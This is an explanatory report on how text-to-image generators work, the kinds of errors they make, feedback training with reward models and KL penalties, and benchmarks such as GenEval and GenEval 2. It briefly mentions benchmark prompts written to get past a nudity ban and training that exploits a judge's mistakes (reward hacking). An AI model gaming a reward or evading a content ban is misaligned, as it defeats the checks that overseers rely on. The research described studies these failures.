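# Multimodal feedback and the errors of text-to-image generators

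## How text-to-image generators work and what feedback on images is

A text-to-image generator, or generator for short, is a computer model that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX models. Generators make mistakes, such as leaving out an object that the prompt names, drawing a hand with six fingers, or showing nearly every doctor as a man. One remedy is feedback, in which people or other models judge the generated pictures and developers use the judgements to retrain the generator, steer it, or discard its bad pictures.

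### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models, and both kinds work by removing noise. For training, a developer takes a captioned picture, mixes in random noise of a known strength, and has a neural network estimate that noise from the spoiled picture and the caption. In slightly simplified notation, the training loss that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) give in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* is the average of

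‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y)‖²

where ε is the noise that went in, x_t is the spoiled picture at noise level t, y is the caption and ε_θ is the network's estimate. The loss shrinks as the estimate approaches the true noise. Training covers every noise level, from a light grain to pure static.

Generation then starts from pure static:

1. A text encoder, usually a language model, turns the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its words in context.
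2. A random-number generator fills a grid with noise.
3. The denoising network takes in the grid, the noise level and the encoded prompt, and returns a direction in which to change the grid. The program moves the grid a short way in that direction and repeats the step, often a few dozen times.
4. A decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

The grid is much smaller than the final picture. Training the strongest diffusion models directly on pixels took 150 to 1,000 days of graphics-processor time, so Rombach and colleagues first trained a separate network to compress and restore pictures, then ran the noise removal on the compressed version. They also added cross-attention, which lets each part of the grid draw on the words of the prompt. Stable Diffusion was developed from this work.

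Flow matching describes step 3 as travel along a path. Time t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), and McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, write each step as

x_next = x + (t_next − t) · v(x, t, c)

where c is the encoded prompt and v, the velocity, is the network's output. The velocity steers the grid towards the average of all the clean pictures that could lie behind the present noisy one. Early on, that average is a blur, because almost any picture could lie behind the noise. The first steps therefore settle only the broad layout, and detail comes later. *Generative Models* (2026) separates the two families by randomness: flow matching follows a fixed path from the starting noise, while diffusion adds fresh noise along the way. In practice the boundary is loose, since the same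 trained network can usually run either way.

*Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes a generator with an image network of 3.8 billion parameters and a text encoder more than five times that size, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter language model GPT-OSS. First, another language model rewrites the user's request into a longer, more explicit prompt. Lens then generates a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in 20 steps, which takes about three seconds on one high-end processor. The rewriting step is now common, and it means some errors can arise before image generation starts.

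### What captioned pictures teach a generator

The classic source of training pictures is the open web. To build the public dataset LAION-5B, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched an archive of web pages for images with alt-text, the description a page supplies in case the image fails to load. They then scored each pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that encodes pictures and text as comparable lists of numbers, and dropped English pairs with a similarity below 0.28. The filtering removed about 90% of some 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained on subsets of these, so CLIP's scores had shaped the generator's training data long before anyone collected feedback on its pictures.

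Image-caption pairs from the web have several flaws as training data. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists captions that do not fit their images, boilerplate, spam, duplicates and unsafe content. Schuhmann's group tagged pornographic and other harmful images but mostly left them in for users to filter. Their detector flagged 3% of the collection. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION issued a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs after researchers found links to suspected child sexual abuse material.

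A generator learns from such pairs which visual patterns go with which words, and how often. McAllister and colleagues point out that the training objective has a single best solution, which the dataset determines. A perfectly trained generator would therefore reproduce the dataset's imbalances. The objective includes no rule that hands have five fingers or that doctors can be women, so the network can learn these facts only from the pictures.

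Training on better captions improves image generators. The Lens team used GPT-4.1, a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text and answers in text), to write new captions for 800 million images, averaging 109 words each. To test the effect, they trained three small generators on the same 130 million images, one with brief captions, one with detailed captions and one with an even mixture. The generator trained only on detailed captions did best on GenEval, a benchmark of object counts, colours and positions. One drawback of the method is that the generator also learns from GPT-4.1's mistakes in describing the images.

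### Why one prompt yields many pictures

"A dog in a park" fits many pictures, and the starting noise determines which one the generator produces. *FlowOpt* (2025) treats the whole run as a single function of the noise and the prompt, so the same noise and prompt produce the same picture if no fresh noise is added along the way. Users control the noise through the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) names the prompt and the seed as the main sources of variation in a trained generator's pictures.

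Noise can also carry a rough layout. In *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024), researchers prepared starting noise with the layout of a lion and then changed the prompt. A prompt for a tiger produced a tiger in the lion's place, but a prompt for a laptop produced an incoherent picture because the network was building the laptop on the lion's outline. The laptop appeared once the researchers switched on classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that runs the network with and without the prompt at each step and amplifies the difference.

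A generator therefore makes a given error in some fraction of its images. Given a prompt for three apples, it may draw three with one seed and four with the next, so a single picture is weak evidence of how reliable it is.

### Kinds of error

A prompt error is a mismatch between the prompt and the picture: a missing, added or miscounted object, or a wrong colour, shape or position. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a prompt for peaches produced a picture of pears.

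An image contains a factual error when it matches the prompt but shows something false about the world. *Addressing Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation through Factual Image Retrieval* (2024) gives the example of a prompt for the Golden Gate Bridge in winter. The generated image shows the bridge under heavy snow, which San Francisco almost never gets.

Malformed drawing covers structural faults in an image, regardless of the prompt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

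Social bias is a systematic skew or stereotype in how a generator shows groups of people when the prompt doesn't specify how to show them. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "a doctor", which may consistently produce a man in a white coat. A single picture of a male doctor is not an error. The bias exists only across many pictures, so a judge that sees them one at a time cannot detect it.

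An unsafe image contains something that a stated policy forbids, such as sexual content, graphic violence or hateful content. *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) includes prompts written to get past a ban on nudity by asking for a European artistic style. An image that breaks the ban may match its prompt exactly, so the same change can make a generator better at following prompts and less safe.

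Much of the literature calls the first three kinds "hallucination", but the definitions conflict. The survey by Chen, Min and colleagues counts any conflict with either the prompt or world knowledge. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) restricts the word to conflicts with facts or common sense and excludes images that merely fail to match the prompt. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) defines a hallucination as a picture that could not occur in the training data, such as a hand with an extra finger. Kasaei and Rohban apply the word to whatever the generator adds beyond the prompt, including the male doctor and oranges in "a bowl of apples". Their formal definition of an object hallucination is so wide that, read literally, it includes the table under the bowl.

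The differences between these errors affect how they can be measured. A checker can detect the error with the pears by comparing the picture with the prompt, but needs to know about San Francisco to detect the error with the snow. The extra finger is visible without the prompt. The rest of this report uses a separate name for each kind of error.

### What counts as feedback

Feedback on a generated picture is multimodal when the judge considers the picture and the prompt together. Some popular scores, such as aesthetic scores, rate only the picture, so an attractive photograph of pears scores just as high when the user asked for peaches.

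A judgement can take several forms. The simplest is a number, such as CLIP's similarity between picture and prompt. A vision-language model can also supply one. Hong and colleagues ask such a model whether a picture contains unrealistic faults, then divide the probability of "no" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives "yes" 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the picture scores 0.75. A judge can also choose the better of two pictures made for the same prompt, which gives a preference pair. An annotator can mark the malformed region of a picture and the words of the prompt that the picture doesn't reflect. The judge can also write a critique. Chen, Du and colleagues have some vision-language models analyse both pictures in writing before choosing between them.

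These forms of feedback differ in how much detail they give a developer. From a score of 0.4 for a street scene, a developer can't tell whether the fault is a missing bicycle or a bent arm. Marked regions and critiques identify the fault, but they take longer to produce and are harder to turn into a training signal.

Human feedback comes from annotators or users, and model feedback comes from an automated judge. Many judges fall between the two, because developers trained them on human choices. Hong and colleagues sort the scores in current use into three groups: models of human preference, object detectors that check for the things named in the prompt, and vision-language models that answer questions about the picture or rate it. Developers use model feedback mostly because it can be produced in large volumes. At each training step, the Lens team generated 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts,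 or about 207,000 pictures over 180 steps. GPT-4.1-mini graded every picture against a checklist that GPT-4.1 had written for that prompt, plus one general item on physical plausibility.

Feedback can act at three points. During training, it changes the generator's parameters, normally in post-training, the short phase after the generator has learned from its large dataset. During generation, it can steer the unfinished picture without changing the parameters. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion models with a small extra network that pushes each step towards pictures with a higher score. After generation, a filter can discard bad pictures or keep the best of several. Aithal and colleagues built a filter that needs no prompt and measures how much the network's estimate of the clean picture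 fluctuated in the last steps. On artificial datasets, it removed over 95% of the impossible pictures and kept 96% of the sound ones. Filtering does not make the generator less error-prone, and the user still pays for the discarded pictures.

### From choices to scores

People find it easier to choose between two pictures than to put a number on one, but most training methods need a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ouyang and colleagues set out for pictures. Give picture A the score r_A and picture B the score r_B. Then

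P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to every score doesn't change these percentages, and a score of 4 has no meaning on its own.

A reward model scores each picture with a single number. To train one, developers collect preference pairs and adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the formula's probability for the recorded choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred picture 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower.

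The formula assumes that a single set of scores describes everyone's preferences. If half the annotators prefer photographs and the other half prefer drawings, the best-fitting scores for the two are equal, as they would be if nobody had a preference. The formula also rules out circular preferences, in which people tend to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

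A reward model only approximates what people want. McAllister and colleagues note that when a generator is trained to raise the reward model's score, qualities the score does not measure can drift. For example, if the reward is for legible lettering, the rest of the picture may get worse. Developers therefore often keep a frozen copy of the generator from before feedback training, called the reference model, and add a penalty for moving away from it.

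The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, hence "KL penalty". The penalty is small if the reference model would have produced the trained generator's pictures about as often, and large if it would hardly ever have produced them. It grows with any kind of change, whether training corrects an error, such as a sixth finger, or introduces one. Developers have to choose its weight carefully, because a weight heavy enough to stop all drift also preserves the errors that the feedback was meant to correct.

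## Theory: why errors arise and what optimising a score does to them

Feedback training starts from a generator that already makes errors, so its effect depends on where those errors come from. Researchers have partial explanations for malformed drawing, prompt errors and social bias. The goal of feedback training can be stated exactly in mathematical form, although real training only approaches it.

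### Pictures from the gaps in the data

When a network estimates the noise in a picture, it also gives a direction in which the noisy picture becomes more probable. This direction is called the score function and is unrelated to a judge's score. Suppose the training pictures fall into two clusters, one on the left and one on the right. Late in generation, the correct direction flips abruptly at the midpoint between them, so that it points towards whichever cluster is nearer. A neural network learns a smooth approximation of that flip.

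Aithal and colleagues argue that this smoothing causes some generated pictures to fall in the gap between clusters, or modes, and they call the effect mode interpolation. If x and y are two realistic samples, the generator produces a blend θx + (1 − θ)y, with θ between 0 and 1, that would almost never occur in real data.

The researchers first tested the idea on single numbers instead of pictures. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers packed tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 100 million numbers the model generated fell between the clusters. More training data and more denoising steps each reduced these strays. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 made strays between the second and third clusters much rarer. Because the researchers had built the data themselves, they could calculate the exact score function and use it in place of the network's estimate. The strays then disappeared, which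 indicates that the learned function caused them, not step-by-step sampling.

The next dataset had small images with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape appeared half the time. About 5% of the generated images contained two of the same shape, which no training image did. The interpolation happened in the network's internal representation, where the images with two squares lay between two groups of ordinary ones; blending pixels would not produce a second square. The team then trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background, and it drew some hands with six to eight fingers. Nobody can calculate the exact score function for hands, so the decisive test is impossible there. The researchers offer mode interpolation only as a "potential hypothesis" for large generators.

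Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, varied the smoothness deliberately. On three clusters of numbers, a smoother learned function produced more strays. On hands, the link between errors in the learned function and malformed pictures was weaker, with an R² of 0.44, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. They also proved a lower bound on the probability density that a model gives to a point at distance δ from the data:

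p(x) ≥ C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

C is the lowest density at the edge of the data, S limits the size of the score function, and L limits how fast it can change. A smoother function has a smaller L, which raises the lower bound on leakage. The bound shows that some leakage is unavoidable, but not how much. Training that discourages excess smoothness produced up to about a quarter fewer impossible pictures.

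*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) offers a rival explanation for extra limbs, based on small networks that process a picture in local patches. Late in generation, each patch was less than about five pixels wide. Distant parts of the picture then turned into sleeves or trouser legs independently, so some trousers came out with three legs. With one setting calibrated to the networks, the paper's formula predicted individual pictures, including the faulty ones, with a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96. For a network with attention layers, which connect distant regions, the median r² was about 0.77. Text-to-image generators also use attention, so the theory may explain less of their behaviour.

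Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, call mode interpolation a partial explanation and consider the root causes an open question. They propose a geometric account in which the model learns directions of variation that real hands lack, such as a changeable number of fingers. On 128 generated hands, a measure of these surplus directions identified the malformed ones better than the filter from Aithal's team.

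Removing all the smoothing would be a poor cure, because a generator that learned the exact score function for a finite set of pictures could only copy them. Kamb and Ganguli show that this function leads back to those same pictures. (In the test with numbers, the exact function described the clusters themselves, so it could still produce new numbers inside them.) *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) adds that some interpolations are desirable because they combine attributes in ways the training data never did. A judge therefore has to distinguish new pictures from impossible ones.

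### Words attached to the wrong objects

A prompt for a red book and a yellow vase may produce a yellow book. The generator has drawn the right objects and colours but failed at binding, which means matching each attribute to its object. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), which describes OpenAI's DALL-E 2, reports that the system was worse than the earlier GLIDE at giving two cubes different colours. The paper suggests this may be because CLIP's encoding does not explicitly bind attributes to objects.

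Some errors arise because CLIP's text encoder works from left to right, so the encoding of each word is influenced by earlier words but not by later ones. In "a green bag and a red apple", the encoding of "red" is influenced by "green". *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) attributes a large, unnatural green area in one picture to this effect. It also documents an error inside the image network, where the word "bird" influenced the region of a bear's mouth and the bear was drawn with something like a beak.

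In *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP with T5, another text encoder, on 1,362 prompts with two objects and two attributes. T5 mixed up the words less often. They then froze the image network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and adjusted the encoded prompt to fit a set of correct pictures. An automated question-answering score rose from 0.36 to 0.75 for colour, from 0.43 to 0.73 for texture and from 0.36 to 0.59 for shape. The image network could therefore draw many scenes that it had got wrong with CLIP's original encoding. However, the adjustment needed correct pictures for every prompt, and many errors remained.

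CLIP may already encode which attribute belongs to which object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that a linear model can read these pairings from CLIP's text encoding. The pairings are lost when CLIP matches text to pictures, but a linear transformation of the text encoding partly restores them. Zarei's team also improved binding with a linear layer on top of CLIP, which suggests that the information is present in a form the image network uses badly.

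*TIE* (2026) reports that the problem persists in generators that rely on CLIP. Lens encodes prompts with a large language model, so findings about CLIP do not necessarily apply to it. *Magnet* (2024) describes another fault in CLIP, whose encodings of objects tend to favour certain attributes over others. Such a tendency is a social bias when the objects are people.

### Does a generator exaggerate the bias in its data?

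Researchers dispute whether a generator merely reproduces the skew in its training pictures or makes it worse. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with its training pictures. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, they define amplification as

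A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For engineers, T was 25 and G was 10, so A was 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points. A averaged 12.57 points across occupations. This is puzzling, because training rewards a generator for matching its data.

Much of the effect came from the choice of captions for comparison. People tend to mention gender when it goes against the stereotype. For example, 68% of captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The test prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer", never mention it. Among pictures of engineers whose captions had no gender words, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated pictures. Restricting the comparison to captions that resembled the prompts and had no gender words reduced average amplification to 4.35 points.

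When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. This figure understates amplification because many captions state the gender and the generator followed them. Among captions that did not state the gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Both results were still statistically different from zero. The study could not isolate the contribution of CLIP's text encoder, whose training data are secret, and it used CLIP to classify gender in the pictures.

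The cause of these errors affects the choice of remedy. If mismatched captions are the main cause, rewriting them may help more than changing how the network learns. Knowing the cause doesn't help a user who types "an engineer" and gets men in nine images out of ten.

Sampling settings complicate the dispute. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) kept trained models fixed and changed only how the models generated pictures. Stronger classifier-free guidance increased bias, probably because it pushes pictures towards the typical example of a category. In small models trained on data with a known skew, weak guidance with few steps reduced the bias below the level in the data, while strong guidance raised it above that level. Adding fresh noise during generation tended to increase bias, although the team had expected the randomness to produce rare kinds of picture more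 often.

Roos and colleagues found that 94.9% to 98.7% of Stable Diffusion's pictures for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" fitted the gender stereotype, depending on the number of steps. Exceptions fell from about one in 20 to one in 77. An automated quality score levelled off while the bias was still rising. The researchers had no matching figure for lawyers in the training data, so the result shows that bias varies with the settings but doesn't show that the generator amplified it. A single amplification figure therefore describes a generator at particular settings.

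### What feedback training aims at

A common form of feedback training looks for the distribution of pictures p(x|c) for prompt c that maximises

E_p[r(x,c)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The first term is the average reward, and the second is the KL penalty, with weight β and reference model p_ref. Ouyang and colleagues give the solution, which takes four steps to derive:

1. The KL divergence is the average under p of log p(x|c) − log p_ref(x|c). The whole objective therefore equals −β times the average of log p(x|c) − log p_ref(x|c) − r(x,c)/β.
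2. Define a new distribution, p\*(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(x,c)/β) / Z(c), where Z(c) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Taking logarithms gives log p_ref(x|c) + r(x,c)/β = log p\*(x|c) + log Z(c). Substituting this into step 1 turns the objective into −β · KL(p ‖ p\*) + β · log Z(c).
4. The last term does not depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at p = p\*.

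Ideal training therefore multiplies each picture's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β) and then rescales, which gives the reward-tilted distribution. The odds between any two pictures change by a factor of exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards.

Suppose the reference model draws a man 70% of the time and a woman 30% of the time for the prompt "a doctor", and the reward is 0.1 higher for every picture of a man. The odds of a man start at 70 to 30, or 2.33. At β = 0.1, training multiplies these odds by e, about 2.72, which raises them to 6.34. Women then appear in 1/7.34, or about 14%, of the pictures.

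| β | Factor on the odds of a man | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 7.39 | 5.5% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 0.3% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means that annotators choose the man 52.5% of the time. Even this slight preference can remove almost all the women if β is small enough.

Equal average rewards do not guarantee stable shares either. Suppose every man scores 0.5, while half of the women score 0.4 and half score 0.6. At β = 0.1, the share of high-scoring women grows by more than the share of low-scoring women shrinks, so the total share of women rises from 30% to about 40%. Comparing only the average reward for each group would not reveal this shift.

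### Why separate scores cannot ask for balance

If a fraction q of the pictures show women, the average reward is

q · r_women + (1 − q) · r_men

This is a straight line in q. If the rewards differ, the line is highest at one end, where all the pictures show men or all show women. If they are equal, the line is flat, and 100 pictures of men score as well as 50 of men and 50 of women. A score given to each picture separately therefore never favours a balanced set over every alternative.

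The KL penalty permits a mixture, but it favours the reference model's mixture. If images of men and women earn equal rewards, the split stays at 70% men and 30% women. To make it even, a developer would have to give images of women a bonus of β · ln(70/30), which is 0.085 at β = 0.1. The right bonus varies by prompt. The same 0.085 would raise the share of women from 50% to 70% in an occupation that was already even, and from 90% to about 95% in one that was mostly women.

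Developers can write the aim directly into a reward for a whole set of pictures. For example, −(q − 0.5)² is highest at an even split, whatever the starting point. Some developers use such rewards for this reason, but they must generate and classify many pictures before they can give any reward.

### Reweighting what the generator already draws

The formula multiplies each picture's probability in the reference model, so a picture with zero probability stays at zero. Very rare pictures can also remain very rare. Suppose correct pictures make up one in 1,000 and receive a reward 1 point higher than the rest. At β = 0.1, their odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, and they end up as 96% of the output. If they start at one in a billion, they end up as only about 0.002%.

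Training also can't reward a rare picture until the generator produces one. A batch of 24 pictures per prompt, the size the Lens team used, has only a 2.4% chance of containing a picture that turns up once in 1,000 attempts.

By the same arithmetic, an extra point from the judge raises the probability of a rare malformed picture from one in 1,000 to 96%. If the judge's score does not depend on the number of fingers, two otherwise identical pictures with five and six fingers keep their original odds relative to each other. Feedback can therefore reduce the malformed hands that mode interpolation may cause, but only if the judge scores them lower than sound hands and the generator also produces sound ones.

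Real training can depart from the formula in either direction, because the formula treats every prompt separately while one network serves them all. Improvements or damage on one prompt may therefore spread to others. If a text encoder gives "a red book and a yellow vase" nearly the same encoding as the prompt with the colours swapped, it will be hard to satisfy both prompts by training only the image network.

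Optimisation also does not reliably reach p\*. Ouyang and colleagues steered generation with PickScore, an automated score meant to reflect human preferences. Weak steering changed almost nothing, and strong steering produced visible artefacts. They blame the reward's gradient, which can point towards small changes that raise the score but spoil the picture. The formula also takes the reward as given, so only experiments can show how closely a judge's scores match what people want, how much this varies between groups of people, and whether a training run improves the pictures before it starts to exploit the judge's mistakes.

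## Benchmarks that count errors in generated images

A benchmark for image generators combines a fixed list of prompts, a way of checking the pictures and a rule for turning the checks into a score. Researchers use the score to compare generators, and some developers use the checking procedure as feedback during training. Prompt errors are the easiest to count, because the prompt states what the picture should contain. Counting factual errors requires outside knowledge, and measuring social bias requires many pictures and a decision about what the right mixture is.

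### Finding and measuring objects

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced one of the most widely used benchmarks for prompt errors. Its 553 prompts follow six templates: one object, two objects, two to four copies of an object, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given position, and two objects in different colours. An object detector does most of the checking. This is a network that locates objects in a picture and reports its confidence in each.

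No GenEval prompt combines count, colour and position, but the same steps would work for "two red apples to the left of a blue cup". Suppose a generator has produced a picture 1,000 pixels wide:

1. The detector finds two apples with confidence 0.97 and 0.93, a possible third apple at 0.45, and a cup at 0.95. For counting, GenEval keeps only detections above 0.9, so the count is two.
2. The program crops the picture to each object, paints the background grey and uses CLIP to compare the crop with captions for ten colours. The best match has to be red for each apple and blue for the cup.
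3. The program compares positions. Object A is to the left of object B if x_A < x_B − 0.1 · (w_A + w_B), where x is the horizontal centre of an object's box and w is its width. If the cup is centred at 700 and is 220 wide, and each apple is 160 wide, an apple's centre must lie to the left of 700 − 38 = 662. Apples at 250 and 430 pass.
4. The picture scores 1 if every check succeeds and 0 otherwise.

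If the second apple is green, the picture scores 0 and the program records the colour error as the reason. GenEval generates four pictures for each prompt, averages the results within each template and then averages the six template scores.

Ghosh and colleagues tuned GenEval's confidence thresholds to human judgement. For most tasks GenEval accepts any detection with confidence above 0.3, but at that threshold the detector found too many copies of an object. Raising the counting threshold to 0.9 increased Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, from 0.37 to 0.65. On 1,200 pictures, GenEval's results matched annotators' judgements 83% of the time, while annotators matched one another 88% of the time. Percentage agreement can be misleadingly high on easy tasks. Almost every one-object picture was correct, so agreement on that task was 95% even though kappa was about zero.

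GenEval misses some errors by design. Outside the counting task it sets no upper limit on objects, so a picture with three books and two laptops is marked correct for the prompt "a book and a laptop". It can count people but not their fingers, so it misses most malformed drawing. The detector is also less reliable on overlapping objects and clip art, and holes in an object can cause errors in the colour check.

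### Asking questions about the picture

GenEval's detector knows 80 kinds of object, which is no help with a prompt for a wet dog or a starry night. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, used questions instead. GPT-3, a language model, splits the prompt into elements and writes two questions about each. For the word "two" in the apple prompt, these might be "Are there two apples?" and "How many apples are there?" A separate question-answering model then answers from the prompt alone, and the program drops any question on which the two models disagree. Finally, a vision-language model answers the remaining N questions from the picture, and the score is the share of expected answers:

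score = (number of expected answers) / N

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, identified several faults in such questions. "Is there a blue cup?" tests two facts at once, and duplicate questions give one part of the prompt extra weight. A vision-language model may also answer that there is no cup and then that the cup is blue. In their method, each question covers one fact, and the program skips questions that no longer make sense. The apple prompt gives six:

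| | Question | When the program asks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are there apples? | Always |
| 2 | Are there two apples? | If 1 is "yes" |
| 3 | Are the apples red? | If 1 is "yes" |
| 4 | Is there a cup? | Always |
| 5 | Is the cup blue? | If 4 is "yes" |
| 6 | Are the apples to the left of the cup? | If 1 and 4 are "yes" |

If one apple is green and the model answers "no" to question 3, the picture scores 5/6, or 0.83. GenEval's rule gives the same picture 0. If the cup is missing, the program skips questions 5 and 6, and counting skipped questions as failures would give a score of 3/6. Every picture in a set could contain a mistake and the average could still be 0.83, so an average of 0.83 doesn't mean that 83% of the pictures match their prompts.

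Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put the whole prompt into a single question. Their VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model gives to the answer "yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | picture, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no.")

The picture with the green apple might score 0.35. A reader could not tell from that score that the apple is the problem. The score is also not the chance that the picture is correct, because the model's probabilities need not match the frequency of errors.

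Lin and colleagues argue that splitting a prompt into questions can destroy its meaning. Given a prompt about an angry person on the phone and a happy person sitting, the Davidsonian method generated a question about whether "the someone" was talking angrily, without specifying which person. They compared the methods on Winoground, where a scorer must match two captions with the same words in a different order to the right pictures. VQAScore succeeded on 46.0% of the items, compared with 85.5% for people. With the same vision-language model, TIFA scored 16.0% and the Davidsonian questions 9.8%, both below the 16.7% expected from guessing.

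All three methods depend on correct answers from the vision-language model, and early models made many mistakes. Cho and colleagues compared the answers of PaLI, a Google model, with those of people. The answers matched on 84% of questions about colour, 67% of questions about counts and only 14% of questions about lettering, where PaLI answered "yes" to almost any picture that contained text. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 80.5% based on PaLI's answers and 59.1% based on people's answers to the same questions. Even so, PaLI and the human raters ranked three generators in the same order, so scores of this kind could support a ranking even when they badly understated the number of errors.

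Newer models have reduced this problem, but the questions still cover only what the prompt mentions. An unrequested dog beside the cup would not change the answer to any of the six questions above. TIFA and the Davidsonian method therefore miss most added objects, so a low error count from either is not evidence that a generator draws only what the user requested.

### How GenEval drifted

Generators change after a benchmark is published, but the benchmark's checking procedure usually stays the same. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, call the benchmark's resulting loss of accuracy benchmark drift. GenEval's detector learned to recognise dining tables from photographs that usually show them from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel, a generator released in 2025, drew a dining table differently, the detector labelled it a bench and GenEval marked the picture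 as wrong.

The team collected 23,226 human judgements of pictures from eight generators to measure the drift. They also built a harder benchmark, GenEval 2, and had people judge pictures for it. The table gives percentages for six of the generators without prompt rewriting. An "atom" is a single object, attribute, count or relation in a prompt.

| Generator | GenEval, automatic | GenEval, human | GenEval 2 atoms, human | GenEval 2 whole prompts, human |
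|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 33.7 | 2.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 4.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 67.0 | 15.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 71.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 82.0 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 31.0 |

The automatic GenEval score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google generator, was 17.7 points too low. Papers often claim progress based on two or three points. The drift from human judgment also changed the ranking, as Gemini ranked behind Qwen-Image and Bagel on GenEval but first among people. The rate of disagreement on individual pictures is at least as high as the gaps between average scores, because wrongly passed and wrongly failed pictures cancel out in an average.

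With rewritten prompts, FLUX.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini each scored at least 94.8% when humans judged the images. GenEval was therefore saturated, with little room left to separate good generators from better ones, but the detector's mistakes hid this.

Work from 2026 also suggests that GenEval rejects correct pictures. In *EPIC* (2026), a method that steers generation without retraining the generator produced 227 pictures that failed GenEval, but GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. The audit covered only failed pictures and relied on another automated judge, so it can't give a corrected overall score. *RAISE* (2026) reports an automatic GenEval score of 0.94 for a method that repeatedly refines pictures and checks them with vision tools. Gemini's automatic score was only 0.82, although people accepted 96.7% of its pictures, so part of RAISE's advantage may come from producing pictures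 that suit the detector.

*Guidance Matters* (2026) found that stronger classifier-free guidance alone can significantly raise GenEval scores. Most of the proposed improvements to guidance that the study tested did worse on average than ordinary guidance at a comparable strength. Roos and colleagues had found that stronger guidance also increases social bias, so a developer who tunes guidance strength for GenEval may get more stereotyped pictures.

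### What GenEval 2 measures

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten atoms. For example, "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. Alibaba's Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts scored highest when humans judged the images, getting 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

Most of that difference follows from the stricter rule. If each atom had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, a three-atom prompt would succeed 62% of the time and a ten-atom prompt 20% of the time. The average over the benchmark's eight prompt lengths would be 38%, close to the observed figure. Some atoms are harder than others, though. Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly only 60% of the time, and recent generators also did poorly on counts and on verbs such as "chasing".

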